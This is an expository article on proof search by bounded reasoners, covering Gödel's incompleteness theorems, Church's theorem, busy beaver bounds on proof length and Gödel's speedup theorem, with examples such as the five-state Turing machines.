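# Unprovable or not yet proved: logical uncertainty for reasoners with limited time and memory

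## What a failed search for a proof does and does not show

A mathematician or a computer program may search a long time for a proof of a statement and find none. Either no proof exists, or every proof is longer than those checked so far. Logicians have worked out since the 1930s which statements a set of axioms can prove or disprove. Theorists of rational belief have asked since about 1950 how confident a reasoner should be in a statement that it has neither proved nor disproved. Every person and every computer is a *bounded reasoner*, meaning that at any moment it has used only finite time and memory, and so has checked only finitely many proofs.

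### Two machines that have not stopped

The difficulty already appears with Turing machines, the simple abstract computers that Alan Turing described in 1936. Such a machine moves along an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step it is in one of a fixed number of states. A table then determines, from the state and the symbol in the current cell, what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. Where the table has a gap, the machine halts. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this five-state machine in 1989:

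| State | Reading 0 | Reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, stay in B |
| C | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, stay in D |
| E | halt | write 0, move left, go to A |

One five-state Turing machine, started in state A on a tape of zeros, halts at step 47,176,870, when it first reads a 0 in state E. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that no five-state machine that halts runs for longer. They also describe Skelet #17, a five-state machine that never halts. It takes its name from the nickname of Georgi Georgiev, whose program failed in 2003 to determine whether the machine halts.

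Suppose an observer watches the two machines side by side and stops at step 40 million, when both are still running. One will halt after another 7,176,870 steps and the other will never halt, but an observer who has only the two tables and the record so far cannot tell which is which. Without some further insight, the observer can only run them longer. The first machine will halt after about seven million more steps, but even after another billion steps of Skelet #17, the observer will learn only that it has not halted yet.

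Running a machine for long enough can sometimes show that it never halts, because its behaviour starts to repeat, but this can take far too long to be practical. Another of Georgiev's unsolved machines, Skelet #1, settles into a repeating pattern after about 5.4 × 10⁵¹ steps, which would take about 10³⁵ years at a billion steps a second. Pavel Kropitz and Shawn Ligocki discovered the pattern by accelerated simulation, which skips over long predictable stretches. Skelet #17 needed a different kind of argument. Its tape encodes a list of whole numbers, and the machine halts only if the first two are zero and all the others are even, so one has to prove that this combination never occurs. The proof in Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, is almost 7,000 lines long.

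Now that the five-state case is settled, an observer who sees a five-state machine still running after step 47,176,870 can conclude that it will never halt. Without the theorem, the long run would not justify this conclusion. The theorem doesn't extend to larger machines in any routine way, because no program can compute the corresponding limit for every number of states. Searches for proofs have the same problem, since there is no computable bound on proof length that a searcher could use to decide when to give up.

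### Theories, proofs and the length of proofs

A *theory* T is a set of axioms that a computer can list, together with fixed rules of proof. A *formal proof* in T is a finite sequence of formulas ending with the theorem, in which each formula is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* uses a slightly stronger definition of a theory, which requires that an algorithm can decide whether any given sentence is an axiom. The usual theories meet this requirement, so a computer can check any supposed proof in them line by line.

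A very simple program can therefore search for proofs. It goes through all finite strings of symbols, shortest first, and halts when it reaches a proof of the sentence φ. If T contains a proof of φ, the program will find it. If T contains none, the program will never halt, but as with Skelet #17, watching it run does not reveal this.

Logicians measure the length of a proof in three ways. Krajíček (1989), in *On the Number of Steps in Proofs*, uses "length" for the number of symbols and counts the formulas, or lines, separately. A proof has at least as many symbols as lines. Bounding the number of symbols by the number of lines is much harder because a single line can hold an enormous formula, as Krajíček and Pudlák (1988) point out in *The Number of Proof Lines and the Size of Proofs*. The third measure is the proof's *code number*, the whole number that stands for it under some fixed numbering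 of strings. With an alphabet of ten symbols, one could read the proof as a decimal numeral, so a proof of a thousand symbols becomes a number of about a thousand digits. Code numbers under such a scheme grow exponentially with the number of symbols.

The choice of measure matters. In *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, Buss gives the example of a theorem that Gödel announced in 1936 without a proof. Andrzej Mostowski proved it in 1952 for length measured in symbols. A proof for length measured in lines came only in 1973, and covered only a restricted class of languages. Here, *proof length* means the number of symbols unless otherwise stated.

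For a given theory T, a sentence is *provable* if it has a proof in T, *refutable* if its negation has one, and *independent* if neither does. A sentence is *unprovable* if it has no proof in T. This includes all independent sentences and, if T is consistent, all refutable ones.

Two theories come up often: Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. PA has a few axioms about zero, successor, addition and multiplication, plus induction for every property its language can express. ZFC is far stronger, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics.

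A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is *sound* if everything it proves is true, which for PA means true of the whole numbers. Soundness is the stronger property because a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods.

Two kinds of sentence correspond to the two machines. A *search statement* (Σ₁ in logical notation) is a claim that some computer search succeeds, for example that Marxen and Buntrock's machine halts. A true search statement is always provable in PA, because one can write out the successful run step by step and PA proves each step correct. A *no-counterexample statement* (Π₁) is a claim that some search never succeeds. Goldbach's conjecture of 1742, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has this form. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state Turing machine that tests the even numbers in turn and halts only if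 it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The conjecture was still open in September 2026, when the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) that an AI model had proved a weaker version. In that version the two numbers need not be prime, but each must have an odd number of prime factors.

A finite run can confirm a true search statement by finding an example, but it cannot confirm a true no-counterexample statement by checking cases one at a time. A long enough run will find a counterexample if there is one. If there is none, a proof has to cover infinitely many cases at once, and there may be no such proof in T.

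### Gödel's two theorems

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that the guarantee does not hold in general. His *first incompleteness theorem*, as strengthened by J. Barkley Rosser in 1936, is that for every consistent theory T containing a small amount of arithmetic (the seven axioms of Robinson arithmetic are enough), some sentence in the language of T is independent of T.

The proof starts by assigning code numbers to formulas and proofs, which turns facts about provability into facts about numbers. A computer can check whether x is the code number of a proof in T of the sentence with code number y, and a formula of arithmetic can express this relation. Gödel constructed a sentence G for which T proves that G holds if and only if no number is the code of a proof of G. Suppose that T proved G. Some number would then code that proof, and T would prove this by calculation. By the equivalence, T would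 also prove the negation of G. So a consistent T does not prove G. Suppose instead that T refuted G. By the equivalence, T would prove the search statement that some number codes a proof of G, which is false because T does not prove G. So T does not refute G either, as long as it proves no false search statements. Rosser constructed a more elaborate sentence for which consistency is enough in both halves of the argument.

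If T is consistent, G is also true, because G is equivalent to the statement that G has no proof in T, and it has none. Popular accounts often describe G as saying that it is unprovable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises caution with this description, because the construction shows only that G and the statement of its unprovability are equivalent, not that they mean the same thing.

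Let T be a consistent theory with somewhat more arithmetic in it, and let Con(T) be the sentence, written in the usual way with code numbers, that T contains no proof of a contradiction. The *second incompleteness theorem* is that T does not prove Con(T). The first half of the argument above can be carried out inside T, so T proves that Con(T) implies G. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which it does not.

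*Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) verifies both theorems in the proof checker Lean. Its version of the second theorem requires only PA with induction restricted to properties that a search could confirm.

Con(T) is a no-counterexample statement, so it too has a corresponding Turing machine. Blanchard and colleagues cite one with 748 states that looks for a contradiction in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. If ZF is consistent, this machine never halts, but neither ZF nor ZFC can prove that. At step 40 million, it is still running, and so are the other two machines, one of which will halt and one of which provably will not. The record of steps up to that point is equally inconclusive for all three.

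### Truth, provability and discovery

People who ask whether a statement "can be proved" may be asking whether it is true, whether it is provable in a particular theory, or whether a particular reasoner can find a proof, and these questions can have different answers.

| Sentence | True? | Provable in ZFC? | Has anyone found a proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marxen and Buntrock's machine halts | Yes | Yes | Yes, by running it |
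| Skelet #17 never halts | Yes | Yes | Yes, by an argument made for this machine |
| The 748-state machine never halts | Yes, if ZF is consistent | No, if ZF is consistent | Only from stronger axioms |
| Goldbach's conjecture | Unknown | Unknown | No |

Yanofsky's *True But Unprovable* uses Gödel's sentence to separate the second question, whether a statement can be proved, from the third, whether anyone has proved it. No amount of ingenuity will ever prove that sentence from the axioms of basic arithmetic. A failed search is direct evidence only about the third question. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the primes, can also be stated as a claim that no counterexample exists, and for 167 years nobody found either a counterexample or a proof. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and the AI model Claude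 produced a proof in November 2026, in about 17 million lines of Lean code. Their proof changed the answer to the third question, but not whether the hypothesis was true or provable.

The first two questions are connected. If a no-counterexample statement is false, it has a counterexample, which PA can verify by calculation. PA therefore refutes every false no-counterexample statement, so any such statement that is independent of PA must be true. A proof that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of PA would also prove the conjecture, though from assumptions that go beyond PA.

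The second question also has no answer until someone names the theory. Any sentence is provable in some theory, if only in one that has it as an axiom, so Gödel did not find truths that cannot be proved at all, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he is commonly misread this way. PA does not prove Con(PA), for example, but ZFC does. An added axiom can also be false. If PA is consistent, then so is PA with the *negation* of Con(PA) as an extra axiom, and this second theory proves the false statement that PA contains a contradiction. A proof in T therefore supports a sentence only as strongly as one's reasons for trusting T. Proving truths that even ZFC does not prove would require axioms that most mathematicians do not currently regard as settled.

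The word "undecidable" is similarly confusing because logicians apply it both to a sentence that a theory can neither prove nor disprove and to a theory for which no algorithm can determine which sentences are theorems.

### A coin, a digit of π and an independent sentence

*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. The discussion site LessWrong introduces it by asking whether the googolth decimal digit of π, the one in place 10¹⁰⁰, is odd. Live Science's *Pi has been calculated to trillions of digits* reports that the record for computing π stood at 314 trillion digits, or about 3 × 10¹⁴, after a server had run for 110 days. The googolth digit is therefore far out of reach. Most people would say it has a 50% chance of being odd, just as they would say a coin that has landed out of sight has a 50% chance of being heads.

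The coin is a case of *empirical* uncertainty. Everything the reasoner knows is compatible with both heads and tails, so it cannot settle the question by thinking and has to look. It can work out the digit by thinking alone, because the definition of π already fixes the answer. One of the two alternatives for the digit contradicts the axioms of arithmetic, though the reasoner does not know which.

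This makes it awkward to apply the usual picture of probability as a weighing of possible worlds. An argument about betting on LessWrong illustrates the problem. A contradiction implies anything, so if the digit is even, say, then supposing it is odd implies that the bettor wins a billion dollars. If the bettor gives that supposition a probability of one half, the bet seems to be worth half a billion. The conclusion is absurd, but the bettor could reach it only by deriving the contradiction, and would then know the digit's parity and no longer give the false alternative a probability of one half. Philosophers and computer scientists have been trying since about 1950 to say what probabilities for unproved sentences should look like instead.

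A more important difference for someone searching for a proof is that enough time and memory would settle the digit but not an independent sentence. PA proves either "odd" or "even" for the digit, and a known calculation would produce the proof in a number of steps that one can estimate beforehand. If a sentence is independent of T, neither the sentence nor its negation contradicts the axioms, and no deduction from T, however long, will settle it. The reasoner would have to adopt new axioms. The independent sentence resembles the coin in that deduction from what the reasoner already accepts can't settle it, but looking at the coin settles the coin, and no observation of the world would do the same for the sentence.

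Goldbach's conjecture could belong with the digit or with the independent sentences. A reasoner who has searched for a proof or a counterexample and found neither does not know whether the search was too short or could never have succeeded.

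## 1936: Why no finite search can certify that a proof does not exist

David Hilbert held that every definite mathematical problem can be settled. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* (2024), he, Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell hoped to deduce all mathematical facts from one consistent theory. Gödel's 1931 results ended that hope, but a theory that leaves some sentences unsettled could still have a mechanical test for which sentences it proves. For example, the axioms for Abelian groups, which describe operations that behave like addition, neither prove nor refute "there are at least two elements", because some of these groups have one element and others have more. Yet an algorithm can decide which sentences follow from the axioms. With such a test for PA or ZFC, a mathematician whose search for a proof had failed could find out whether one exists.

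Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had posed the problem of finding such a test for pure logic in a 1928 textbook. They called it the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem. Church (1936), in *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem*, defined it as the problem of finding an effective method that determines, for any expression in a system's notation, whether the system proves it.

### Church's theorem

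Proving that no effective method exists requires a definition of "effective method". Church (1936), in *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*, proposed one based on the lambda calculus, a notation for computing by rewriting formulas according to fixed rules. A second definition, based on systems of equations, proved to cover the same functions, and Church took this agreement as evidence that both were right. He then proved that no effective method can determine whether a given formula will ever reach a form that needs no further rewriting. This result implies that the decision problem is unsolvable for any theory that can describe the rewriting and satisfies a condition somewhat stronger than consistency.

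Church's note extended the result to pure logic. If a theory has finitely many axioms, one can join them into a single sentence U. The theory proves Q exactly when pure logic proves "U implies Q", so a test for pure logic would also be a test for the theory. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), Turing independently reached the same conclusion using his machines. His journal received the paper on 28 May, six weeks after a different journal received Church's note.

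The usual modern proof starts from the *halting problem*, which asks whether a given program ever halts. Suppose a program H could always answer correctly. One could then write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to check whether p halts when given its own text. If p halts, D runs forever, and if p runs forever, D halts. Given its own text, D would halt if and only if it did not halt, so H cannot exist. Now let T be a sound theory that contains basic arithmetic. Like PA, T proves "this program halts" for every program that does halt, and for no others, because T proves nothing false. An algorithm that decides whether any given sentence is a theorem of T would therefore solve the halting problem.

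*Church's theorem*, in the form used here, is that no algorithm decides which sentences are theorems of T. The argument just given assumes that T is sound, but the theorem also holds if T is only consistent. Saitou and Noguchi checked this stronger version in Lean for every consistent theory that includes induction for search statements.

### No computable bound on proof length

Suppose there were a computable function f such that every theorem of n symbols has a proof of at most f(n) symbols. Given a sentence of n symbols, someone could calculate f(n) and check each of the finitely many strings of up to f(n) symbols to see whether it is a proof of the sentence. If one of them is, the sentence is a theorem. If none is, the sentence has no proof at all, because a theorem would have one within the bound. This procedure would always finish and correctly decide whether the sentence is a theorem.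 Church's theorem rules out any such procedure, even one that takes longer than the age of the universe, so f cannot exist.

No computable f can therefore bound proof length. However fast f grows, some theorem of n symbols has no proof of f(n) or fewer symbols. There must be infinitely many such theorems, because if there were only finitely many, f could be adjusted to cover them and would then be a computable bound. In a short 1983 note, reproduced in *Length of proofs; Parikh; Sazonov* (Peccatte, 1998), the mathematician Joel Spencer called this a folk theorem that was surely known in the 1930s. In one of his versions, some theorems of n symbols have no proof shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ × 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. He warned against summarizing this as "short theorems with long proofs", because n may be very large, and the theorems themselves may therefore be long.

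Whether proof length has a computable bound also depends on the theory. Calude and Staiger (2022), in *Long and short proofs*, prove that no such bound exists for consistent theories with enough arithmetic, and note that this result covers PA, ZFC and the theory of groups. The result fails for the theory of Abelian groups, first-order Euclidean geometry, and Presburger arithmetic, which has addition of whole numbers but no multiplication. Each of these has an algorithm for theoremhood, which can be used to compute a bound. The algorithm picks out the theorems among all sentences of n symbols, one searches for a proof of each, and the length of the longest proof found is the bound. In Presburger arithmetic, a search that reaches this bound without finding a proof shows that none exists. A theory has a computable bound on proof length exactly when it has an algorithm for theoremhood.

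### The busy beaver function

Even in PA or ZFC, there is a bound on how long a search needs to be. There are finitely many theorems of up to n symbols, and each has a shortest proof. Let L(n) be the length of the longest of these shortest proofs. Searching all proofs of up to L(n) symbols would settle whether any given sentence of n symbols is a theorem. But nobody can compute L(n) in general, so a searcher has no general way to tell when the search has gone that far.

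Tibor Radó introduced a function with the same property for Turing machines in 1962. The *busy beaver function* BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that halts when started on a tape of zeros. Marxen and Buntrock's machine runs for BB(5) steps before halting. Anyone who knew BB(n), or any larger number, could find out whether an n-state machine halts on that tape by running it for that many steps, as one now can for five states. No program can produce such numbers for every n, because such a program would solve the halting problem.

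The two functions are closely related. Lacerda (2014), in *Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver*, considers the program that searches for a proof of φ, shortest first. Its text consists of φ and a fixed search routine of, say, c symbols. If φ is a theorem of n symbols, the program halts, and it has had to take at least as many steps as the proof has symbols. Measuring programs by the length of their text instead of by states, and ignoring a small correction that Lacerda also leaves out, one gets

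L(n) ≤ BB(n + c).

For a sound theory, a method for computing L would also yield a method for computing BB, so each function can be computed from the other. Given L, one could search for a proof that each n-state machine halts, checking proofs up to the length that L gives for a sentence of that size. The search would find a proof for exactly the machines that halt. Running those machines until they halt would show the longest running time, which is BB(n).

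Lacerda pairs this with an older argument by Gregory Chaitin about counterexamples. The 25-state machine that tests Goldbach's conjecture must halt within BB(25) steps if it halts at all, so anyone who knew BB(25) could settle the conjecture by checking a finite number of cases. Together, the two bounds give a method for finding Gödel sentences. If a no-counterexample statement has no counterexample within its bound and no proof in T within L(n), it is true but unprovable in T. But no program can compute these bounds in general, and Lacerda expects them to be unknown for any hypothesis one might want to test.

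We cannot always derive the numbers from T, either. Suppose ZFC proved that BB(748) is at most some particular number N. ZFC could then prove, by a calculation of N steps, that the 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF never halts. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove this.

### Listing theorems and telling them from refutable sentences

A program can list the theorems of T by printing the last line of every proof it comes to. No program can list exactly the sentences that T does not prove. If one could, we could run both programs and wait for φ to appear in one of the lists, which would decide whether T proves φ, and no program can decide that for every φ. Church used this argument for his formulas in the lambda calculus, in a corollary he credits to Rosser. A program that reports "no proof exists" and is never wrong must therefore miss infinitely many unprovable sentences,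 because if it missed only finitely many, we could add them by hand.

Allowing mistakes on independent sentences does not make provability decidable. No program can answer "yes" for every provable sentence, "no" for every refutable one, and either "yes" or "no" for every independent one.

Aaronson's *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* gives a short argument based on what he calls the *consistent guessing problem*. It concerns machines that either accept or reject if they stop. The problem is to write a program P that always halts, answering "accept" for every machine that accepts and "reject" for every machine that rejects. For machines that run forever, P may give either answer. If P exists, it can be used to build a machine Q that takes the description of any machine M, runs P to determine what M does when given its own description, and does the opposite of P's answer. Q always halts,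 because P does. So when Q is given its own description, P must answer correctly whether Q accepts or rejects. But Q then does the opposite, which is a contradiction, so P does not exist.

To apply this to proofs, take the sentence "M accepts". If M accepts, writing out its run gives a proof of the sentence in T, and if M rejects, it gives a refutation. A program that could tell provable sentences from refutable ones would solve the consistent guessing problem. The argument also proves Church's theorem, assuming that T is consistent but not that it is sound. Logicians say that the provable and the refutable sentences are *recursively inseparable*. *Pseudo-uniform reducibility* (Smullyan, 1963) states the result for every consistent theory in which one can define all computable sets.

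### What a theory proves about its own missing proofs

If T is consistent and has enough arithmetic for the second incompleteness theorem, it cannot prove of any sentence φ that φ has no proof in T. The fact that no program can recognise every unprovable sentence does not by itself rule out such proofs for particular sentences.

A contradiction implies everything, so an inconsistent theory proves every sentence. A theory in which even one sentence lacks a proof must therefore be consistent. This argument is simple enough to carry out inside T. It requires T to prove that a proof of "A implies B" and a proof of A can be combined into a proof of B, which is one of the standard conditions that Saitou and Noguchi verify for the formula expressing provability. So if T proved "φ has no proof in T", it would also prove Con(T), which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

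It makes no difference how obvious the status of φ is. PA refutes 0 = 1 in a few lines, so if PA is consistent, 0 = 1 has no proof in PA, but PA does not prove this, because the claim amounts to Con(PA). For any particular length, PA can prove that 0 = 1 has no proof of up to that many symbols, by checking every candidate. Whenever PA proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. A reasoner who accepts only what PA proves will therefore recognise every successful search for a proof in PA, but can never conclude that a search is hopeless.

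### How independence proofs work

Mathematicians do prove that particular sentences are unprovable in a theory T, by reasoning outside T. One way is to build a *model*, a structure in which all the axioms of T hold and φ is false. Rules of proof never lead from truths to a falsehood, so T cannot prove φ. For example, the group axioms do not prove that xy = yx for all x and y. The six ways of rearranging three objects satisfy the axioms when xy means "do y, then x", but swapping the first two objects and then the last two gives a different arrangement from doing the swaps in the other order. A table with 36 entries is enough to check this. No algorithm can decide, for every sentence, whether the group axioms prove it, but this small table certifies that they do not prove this one.

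PA and ZFC have no finite models, so we have to reason about infinite structures, and we do that reasoning within some theory. A proof that ZFC leaves a sentence undecided normally assumes that ZFC is consistent, which ZFC does not prove.

Another way is to derive T's consistency from the sentence. If T together with φ proves Con(T), then a consistent T does not prove φ, since otherwise it would prove Con(T) by itself. Aaronson (2018), in *Incompleteness ex machina*, illustrated this with the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open. A proof that the hypothesis was equivalent to Con(ZFC) would have shown that ZFC, if consistent, could not prove it. It would also have made the hypothesis provable from stronger axioms that imply Con(ZFC).

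These methods cannot cover every case. Suppose that U is a sound theory and that, for every sentence φ without a proof in T, U proves that φ has no proof in T. An algorithm could then search at the same time for a proof of φ in T and for a proof in U that there is none. One search would succeed, and the answer would be right because U is sound. This would decide theoremhood in T, which no algorithm can do. So for every sound U, there are sentences unprovable in T that U cannot prove to be unprovable in T. Adding axioms to U covers more of these sentences, but never all of them as long as a computer can still list the axioms. Aaronson points out that no algorithm can choose the new axioms infallibly either.

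### Whether the results bear on a given sentence

All these theorems are about methods that have to work for every sentence, so they arguably establish little about any particular one. For a single sentence φ, either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" correctly answers whether T proves φ. Church similarly noticed that nobody can pick out one term of his uncomputable sequence and prove that its value can't be calculated. He asked whether each term might have its own method even though no general method exists, and thought the best answer was perhaps that the question has no meaning. In 2018, Aaronson thought it unclear whether incompleteness affects the problems that mathematicians mostly work on, leaving aside those about infinite sets.

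Church's theorem implies that for any rule for when to give up searching for a proof, one can write down a particular sentence on which the rule fails. The theorem does not establish how many sentences are out of reach or how often a long search succeeds. Evidence about that has to come from elsewhere, for instance from statistics of halting times.

If T is consistent, the rule "search all proofs of up to f(n) symbols, and if none turns up, conclude that there is no proof" fails for every computable function f. To see why, consider a machine Q that applies the rule to the sentence "Q accepts", then rejects if the search finds a proof and accepts if it doesn't. If the search found a proof, Q would reject, and T would both prove and refute "Q accepts". Since T is consistent, the search finds nothing and Q accepts. T can then prove "Q accepts" by writing out the run, but every proof is longer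 than f(n) symbols, so the rule wrongly classes the sentence as unprovable. Kleene (1950), in *A Symmetric Form of Gödel's Theorem*, gave a general construction of this sort. From any two lists meant to separate his inseparable pair of sets, one can compute a specific number that is in neither list.

A theorem with a very long proof can still be easy to recognise as true. Calude and Staiger build on a result that Juris Hartmanis published in 1976. For every computable f there is an infinite set of theorems, together with a program that recognises them, such that the shortest proof of each theorem is at least f(s) symbols long, where s is the amount of memory the program uses on it. So the length of a theorem's proof in T is a poor guide to how difficult or important the theorem is.

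Unprovability is also the normal case for a more natural family of sentences than those built to defeat a rule. If we toss a coin a million times and write down the result as a string of a million bits, the sentence "no program shorter than 999,990 bits prints this string" is true with a probability of more than 99.9%. This is because there are so few programs that short that they can print fewer than one in a thousand of all million-bit strings.

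If ZFC is consistent, it does not prove this sentence. *Hardness of Ruling Out Short Proofs of Kolmogorov Randomness* (2023) explains why, using an idea due to Chaitin. If ZFC proved a sentence of this form for some million-bit string, a program could search through ZFC's proofs for the first such sentence and print the string it mentions. That program would be far shorter than 999,990 bits, so the sentence would be false. The program's run, written out, would be a proof of this in ZFC, so ZFC would be inconsistent. For these sentences, unlike for Goldbach's conjecture, anyone who accepts that ZFC is consistent can rule out a proof before searching for one.

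## From 1936: Gödel's speedup theorem and its later proofs

For every computable bound, PA has theorems whose shortest proofs exceed it, but another theory may prove the same theorems in far fewer symbols. Logicians call this shortening *speedup*. Gödel announced the first theorem about it in 1936 in "Über die Länge von Beweisen" ("On the Length of Proofs"), a two-page note that was his only paper on the subject.

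The note compares arithmetics of different orders. First-order arithmetic is PA, whose variables stand for whole numbers. Second-order arithmetic also has variables for sets of whole numbers, third-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of such sets, and so on. Each proves the one before it consistent, so it can prove some sentences that the one before it cannot. Gödel's claim concerns the sentences that both can prove. As Buss restates it, no computable function bounds the number of lines a theorem's proof needs in arithmetic of order i in terms of the number it needs in arithmetic of order i + 1. For example, for some k, a theorem of PA has a proof of k lines in second-order arithmetic but no proof of 10ᵏ or fewer lines in PA.

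Gödel never published a proof of his speedup theorem. Others have since proved several versions of it, and the simplest example of speedup comes from a small change to his sentence G.

### A sentence with only long proofs

Choose a number N. The construction that produced G also produces a sentence S(N) for which PA proves the following equivalence:

S(N) holds if and only if no proof of S(N) in PA has fewer than N symbols.

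Loosely speaking, S(N) is the sentence "This sentence has no proof in PA with fewer than N symbols". Assume that PA is consistent, and suppose that it had a proof of S(N) with fewer than N symbols. The proof can be checked in PA, so PA would prove that S(N) has a proof that short. By the equivalence, PA would then also refute S(N), contradicting its consistency. Every proof of S(N) in PA therefore has at least N symbols, and since S(N) is equivalent to this fact, it is true.

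Unlike G, S(N) has a proof in PA. Only finitely many strings have fewer than N symbols, and PA can prove by calculation that none of them is a proof of S(N). S(N) then follows by the equivalence. With an alphabet of ten symbols, there are about 10ᴺ⁻¹ strings to check, so this proof is far longer than N symbols. Later work on finite consistency statements yields much shorter proofs, though none with fewer than N symbols.

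S(N) has a much shorter proof if we add Con(PA) to PA as an axiom. The argument that a consistent PA has no short proof of S(N) is elementary enough to write out in PA itself, which gives a proof of "if PA is consistent, then S(N)". With the new axiom, S(N) follows in one more step. The argument is the same for every N, so we can write it once for all numbers n and substitute N at the end. The resulting proof has a fixed number of symbols, plus the symbols needed to write N a few times. If N is 10¹⁰⁰, its numeral has 101 digits, while every proof of S(N) in PA has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

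PA cannot use this shortcut because it does not prove "S(n) holds for every n". If it did, substituting a large enough N would give a proof of S(N) with fewer than N symbols. PA therefore proves S(1), S(2), S(3) and so on only one at a time, with proofs whose length grows without limit.

PA does, however, have a short proof by cases that S(N) *has* a proof. If PA is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, including S(N). If PA is consistent, S(N) has no proof with fewer than N symbols, and PA can prove S(N) by checking every string shorter than that. Someone working in PA can therefore know that a proof of S(N) exists without being able to write one down. PA has no short proof that "S(N) is provable" implies S(N), because the two proofs together would give a short proof of S(N). Buss reports in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh* that Rohit Parikh described such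 sentences in 1971.

Saitou and Noguchi verified in Lean that some sentences have only long proofs. Their version measures a proof by its code number and replaces N with f(e), where f can be any computable function and e any number. Their example is the function supexp, where supexp(e) is a tower of e twos with e itself at the top. For instance, supexp(2) is 2^(2²), which is 16, and supexp(3) is 2^(2^(2³)), which is 2²⁵⁶. For every e, they obtain a true and provable sentence whose proofs all have code numbers of at least supexp(e).

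In their numbering, a proof of n characters has a code number of roughly 2ⁿ, so a lower bound on code numbers gives a much smaller lower bound on proof length. For e = 3, the proof must have at least about 256 characters. For e = 4, it must have at least about 2^65,536 characters, a number with 19,729 digits. Saitou and Noguchi suggest taking e to be around 10⁹ to get a provable sentence whose proofs are all too long for a human to write down or read, but e = 4 is enough.

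### Any unprovable sentence shortens some proofs

Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1971), in *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms*, proved that adding any unprovable sentence as an axiom has the same effect as adding Con(PA). Let T be a theory that contains basic arithmetic, and let σ be a sentence that T does not prove. Then for every computable function f, T has a theorem whose shortest proof in T is longer than f(n), where n is the length of the theorem's shortest proof when σ is added to T as an axiom.

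Pudlak (1998) gives a proof of a few lines in *The Lengths of Proofs*. Suppose that for some computable f, which we can take to be increasing, there were no such theorem. For any sentence φ, the sentence "σ or φ" has a trivial proof with σ as an axiom, which states σ and infers "σ or φ". We can calculate the length n of this proof from φ. If T proves "σ or φ", by our supposition it does so in at most f(n) symbols. Checking all strings up to that length would therefore decide whether T proves "σ or φ".

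But T proves "σ or φ" exactly when T plus the axiom not-σ proves φ. The check would thus decide, for every φ, whether T plus not-σ proves φ. T plus not-σ is consistent, because T does not prove σ, and it contains basic arithmetic, so by Church's theorem no method can decide which sentences it proves. Hence no computable f bounds the lengths.

When proof length is measured in symbols, Gödel's claim follows from this result. Arithmetic of order i + 1 proves that arithmetic of order i is consistent, but arithmetic of order i does not prove this. The consistency statement can therefore serve as σ, and proving it in the stronger theory adds only a fixed number of symbols to each proof.

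The theorem covers every computable f, but the sentences in the proof are artificial. The short proof of "σ or φ" does not use φ, and the argument does not identify a particular φ. Sentences like S(N) are more explicit. According to Pudlak, the corresponding result for finite consistency statements covers only functions that T can prove to have a value for every input, and needs an extension of T that proves Con(T).

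*The cohesive and stable Ramsey theorems and proof size* (2026) finds that a more familiar kind of axiom can greatly shorten proofs of simple sentences. It starts from a weak theory of whole numbers and sets of them, and adds a principle about colouring pairs of numbers. For some finite consistency statements, the shortest proofs without this principle are longer than any fixed number of nested exponentials of the length of the shortest proofs with it.

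Nobody can compute a bound on the speedup, for a reason closely related to the problem of the failed search. To bound the length of T's proofs for all theorems of T that T plus σ proves in at most n symbols, we could search for a proof in T of each of the finitely many sentences that T plus σ proves in that length. But the searches for sentences that T does not prove would never end. If a program could list exactly the sentences that T plus σ proves and T does not, we could drop those sentences as they appeared, and the longest proof found for the rest would be the bound. This would contradict the theorem of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski, so no such program exists. Royer's *Two recursion theoretic characterizations of proof speed-ups* (1989) characterizes speedup between two systems by a condition of this kind, that no program can generate a list separating the stronger system's new theorems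 from the old ones.

Saitou and Noguchi also verified the theorem of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski in Lean. In their version, T need not contain arithmetic, provided that no algorithm decides the theorems of T plus not-σ. In their example, f(x) = 2ˣ⁺¹, and some theorem's smallest proof code in T plus σ is less than the binary logarithm of its smallest proof code in T.

### Why lines are harder than symbols

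Gödel measured the length of a proof in lines, and the argument through "σ or φ" does not work for that measure. The argument relies on checking every string of up to f(n) symbols, which is possible because there are finitely many. A single line can hold an arbitrarily long formula, so there are infinitely many ten-line proofs.

The number of lines in a proof also depends heavily on how we write the axioms. The logician William Craig's method replaces the axioms of PA with all sentences of the form "A and k = k", where k is the code number of an ordinary PA proof of A. A computer can recognise these axioms, and they have the same consequences as the usual ones. But every theorem now has a proof of a few lines, which states the right axiom and drops "and k = k". No stronger theory can offer much speedup over this version of PA if we count lines. If we count symbols, the method barely shortens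 proofs, because under an efficient numbering k has about as many binary digits as the proof it codes has symbols.

Theorems about the number of lines in a proof therefore usually assume a *schematic* system, which has a finite list of patterns for its axioms and rules. One such pattern is "P implies (Q implies P)", where P and Q can be any formulas.

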